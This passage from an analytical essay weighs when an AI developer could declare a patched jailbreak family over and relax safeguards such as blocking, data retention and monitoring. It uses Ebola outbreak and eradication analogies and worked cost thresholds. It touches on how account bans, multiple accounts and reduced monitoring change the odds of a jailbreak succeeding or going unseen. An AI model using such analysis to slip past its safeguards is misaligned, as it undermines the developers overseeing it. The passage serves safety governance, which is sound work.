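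Account bans can considerably reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt has a 1% chance of working and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The chance of a success before the ban is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%, compared with 63% for someone who can make 100 attempts safely. An attacker with ten accounts would have an 84% chance, assuming that the company doesn't connect them. To get real numbers, a developer could let testers use ordinary accounts without telling the monitoring team, and record how many attempts they make before somebody stops them.

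## What a declaration would change and what threshold it needs

Parag and colleagues point out that declaring an outbreak over too late can hurt farming, trade and tourism by keeping controls in place longer than necessary. A developer that declared a jailbreak family over would usually keep the patch, so the declaration would matter only if the developer relaxed another control. How sure the developer needs to be that the family is over depends on which control it relaxes.

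### When the response team could leave

In the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur Province, an Ebola Response Team coordinated by WHO and the DRC's health ministry arrived on 8 May and, following the 42-day rule, left on 24 July. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues calculated, for the start of each week, how likely further cases would be if the team left then. They assumed transmission would immediately return to its level before the team arrived, when each patient infected about 2.8 others.

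That level is hard to know. For the outbreak in Likati a year earlier, Thompson and colleagues estimated an R of 1.49 before the response team arrived, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 2.81. The outbreak would have died out without help at the bottom of that range, while new cases would have nearly tripled with each generation at the top.

With perfect detection, the team would have had to stay two weeks longer to meet a 1% threshold than a 5% one. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues don't call either threshold correct, because the choice depends on how much risk policymakers will accept. If the risk fell by four percentage points in those two weeks, staying was worthwhile only if preventing a new outbreak was worth more than 50 weeks of the team's work (two weeks divided by 0.04).

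A stricter threshold also makes guesses about detection matter more. When the researchers let the detection probability range from 50% to 100%, with an average of 75%, instead of fixing it at 75%, the 5% date stayed at 13 August, but the 1% date moved a week later, to 3 September. This is probably because the small chance of very poor detection makes up more of the risk that remains late in the wait.

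Declaring an Ebola outbreak over normally begins 90 days of heightened surveillance, the period that Djaafara and colleagues also recommend. The clusters that appeared in Liberia and Guinea 51 and 76 days after their declarations both fell within such a period, but Guinea's 2021 outbreak began years after it had ended. A developer could likewise decide separately when to relax its safeguards and when to stop checking whether a patched technique has returned.

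### What a developer could relax

Broad blocking is the most obvious thing a declaration could change. Anthropic set a much larger safety margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so it blocks more requests that are probably harmless. According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), up to 5% of early Fable sessions had at least one request rerouted to a weaker model. The June patch then added more false alarms.

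These interruptions can drive away a developer's customers. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

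A declaration could also change data retention. Anthropic says that keeping customer data for 30 days "carries real costs for us with customers". Companies in regulated industries found the requirement especially difficult, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private test questions because of it. Retention helps because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work.

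The developer could also reduce extra monitoring, such as Anthropic's round-the-clock watch on reports, or give the family lower priority in its bounties. Lowering the bounty priority may save little money, because a researcher who revived an old, narrow technique would have earned little or nothing from two past Anthropic programmes. An early one offered up to $15,000 for "novel, universal" jailbreaks, and a later one, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal ones.

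Anthropic has already relaxed its blocking and data retention without declaring any jailbreak family over. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, which cut biology interventions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and educational questions. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, promising in *Made with Fable 5.1* about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session. It also let eligible business customers use both Fable models without data retention. It cited better classifiers and customers' needs as its reasons, not a quiet period.

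Part of the 60% comes from a change of policy, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, although it still passes requests for exploits to a weaker model. The Amazon researchers had mostly used their technique to get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities, which no longer counts as a jailbreak on Fable 5.1. An observer counting quiet months since the June patch should therefore leave out Fable 5.1, or count only jailbreaks that produce exploit code.

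### A rule for relaxing a measure

The calculation is simplest for a measure that limits the damage from a return but doesn't make a return less likely. Keeping the measure costs something every month. Lifting it saves that cost but adds to the harm if the family comes back. On average, lifting it is the cheaper choice when

chance of return × added loss < monthly cost × number of months

The added loss is the difference between the harm from a return without the measure and the harm with it. Dividing both sides by this loss gives the highest acceptable chance of return. If a measure costs 2 units a month, keeping it for six months costs 12 units, which gives these cut-offs:

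| Added loss if the family returns | Highest acceptable chance of return in six months | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30% | 70% |
| 200 | 6% | 94% |
| 240 | 5% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 98.8% |

So 95% is the right threshold only when the added loss is 20 times the burden of keeping the measure. The units here are invented, and in practice the hardest part would be measuring customer annoyance and assistance with a cyberattack on the same scale.

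In the earlier worked example with a 50% starting probability, six quiet months left about a 6% chance of a new discovery in the next six months if the developer detected every discovery, and 30% if it detected one in ten. With perfect detection, the developer could barely justify lifting a measure if the added loss were 200. With 10% detection, it should keep the measure unless the added loss is below about 40.

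A threshold also needs a time period, because a 5% chance of return each month adds up to 46% over a year. When discoveries are rare and their rate is constant, the loss from keeping the measure and the expected loss from lifting it grow at about the same pace, so the developer can compare monthly figures. For example, if keeping the measure causes a loss of 2 units a month and lifting it would add 200 units to the loss from a return, the developer should lift it when it expects the family to return less than once every 100 months.

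Broad blocking is harder to assess because it also makes a return less likely. Suppose a return would cause a loss of 300 units with or without the block, and lifting the block would raise the chance of a return over six months from 2% to 5%. The expected loss would rise by 9 units (0.03 × 300), less than the 12 units saved, so the developer should lift the block.

The 5% can't come from a quiet period with the block in place. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues could at least use data from before the response team arrived. A developer can challenge-test the looser classifier before releasing it. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to test Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests.

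The added loss depends on how quickly the developer would notice a return and could restore the measure. If a return did 10 units of harm a week, noticing it after two weeks would limit the loss to 20 units, and the acceptable chance of return would be 60%. If noticing took 20 weeks, the loss would be 200 units and the acceptable chance only 6%. The developer therefore has good reason to relax broad blocking before monitoring or retention.

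More capable models can also increase the added loss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin because the model is better at cybersecurity, even while reducing false alarms.

### When to stop looking

Ecologists have proposed a cost-based rule for deciding when to stop surveying for an invasive plant. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) say it is "fanciful" to be certain that a species is gone, because surveyors miss plants and seeds survive in the soil. They reject arbitrary 1% and 5% thresholds. Instead, they calculate how many years of surveys without a sighting to require before stopping, to minimise the total expected cost, including the cost of stopping too soon.

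In a simplified version with invented numbers, a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the plant is still present. Each survey costs 2 units and has a 50% chance of finding the plant if it is there. Stopping too soon costs 200 units. The manager should continue as long as another empty survey would reduce the expected loss by more than 2 units, and so should stop after six empty surveys, when the chance that the plant remains is 1.5%.

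If each survey has only a 10% chance of finding the plant, the manager should stop after 20 surveys, when there is still an 11% chance that the plant remains. Poor detection leads to a longer search but less confidence at the end, because each extra survey adds little evidence that the plant is gone. A fixed 95% threshold would require 28 surveys, eight more than are worth their cost. With 50% detection, the same threshold would let the manager stop after five surveys, one too few.

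For a jailbreak family, the equivalent of an empty survey is a challenge test that finds no working variant, not a month without sightings. The developer would also need to estimate how often its tests find a working variant when one exists. A follow-up paper, *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, notes that detection and persistence are often hard to estimate and uses the pattern of past sightings instead. For jailbreaks, that method would have the same weakness as Smith and Solow's test.

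### Severity ratings and closing a case

A severity rating could help with the other side of the calculation, the harm from a return. Anthropic has published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A score of zero makes the whole jailbreak CJS-0.
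- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain it. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

Capability gain and breadth help estimate the added loss, while discoverability is relevant to the chance of a return. But none of the axes measures whether a technique still works after a patch. Anthropic can also raise the calculated score, for instance if a jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with "other open findings", but can't lower it.

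That phrase implies that findings can be closed, but the draft has no rule for closing one. Anthropic is clearer about when to start a response. For the most severe jailbreaks, it plans to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

A fresh assessment can still produce a lower rating. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been a large capability gain then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Rating severity this way is sensible, and the lower rating could justify relaxing a measure, but it would not be evidence that a patch had worked.

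*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that the US government rate jailbreaks by how universal they are, how long they keep working within an interaction, how dangerous the results are and how widely they could spread. Officials would reproduce each attack and its variants, then choose a response, which could go as far as cutting off public access to the model. The proposal similarly has no step for deciding when to end that response. Such a step would be especially valuable for a suspension, because a month without access is far more disruptive than a month with some extra false alarms.

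### How relaxing a measure affects later evidence

A declaration could improve surveillance in some ways. Staff would have more time for newer jailbreaks, and evaluators who object to data retention might test the model more fully. Fewer false alarms would also make real jailbreaks easier to find. In the earlier example, reviewers had to find ten successful jailbreaks among about 1,000 false alarms. Cutting the false alarms by 60% without missing any more jailbreaks would raise the share of alerts that are real from 1% to 2.4%.

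But relaxing retention can remove the evidence that a declaration relies on. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's replacement, which keeps the data in customers' own cloud storage. Automated systems look for misuse over a rolling period, and the customer's staff review the flags. This seems a reasonable compromise on privacy, though Anthropic might not learn which flags were real jailbreaks.

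Until the new system is ready, some customers use the models without having their conversations retained. This leaves a bigger gap, because nobody can later search those conversations for a newly discovered variant. Anthropic reports that attackers have stolen business customers' credentials, so it can't assume this traffic is safe.

A developer that reduces its monitoring will probably see fewer cases whether or not the family is finished. In the example with a 50% starting probability, a second quiet six months raised the chance of no discovery in the next six months from 0.94 to 0.98 with perfect detection. If detection fell to one in ten after the first six months, the chance would rise only to 0.95. A developer that still assumed perfect detection would then underestimate the risk of a return by more than half. It should lower its estimate of the detection probability on the day it reduces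 monitoring, and rerun its challenge tests regularly to replace some of the lost evidence.
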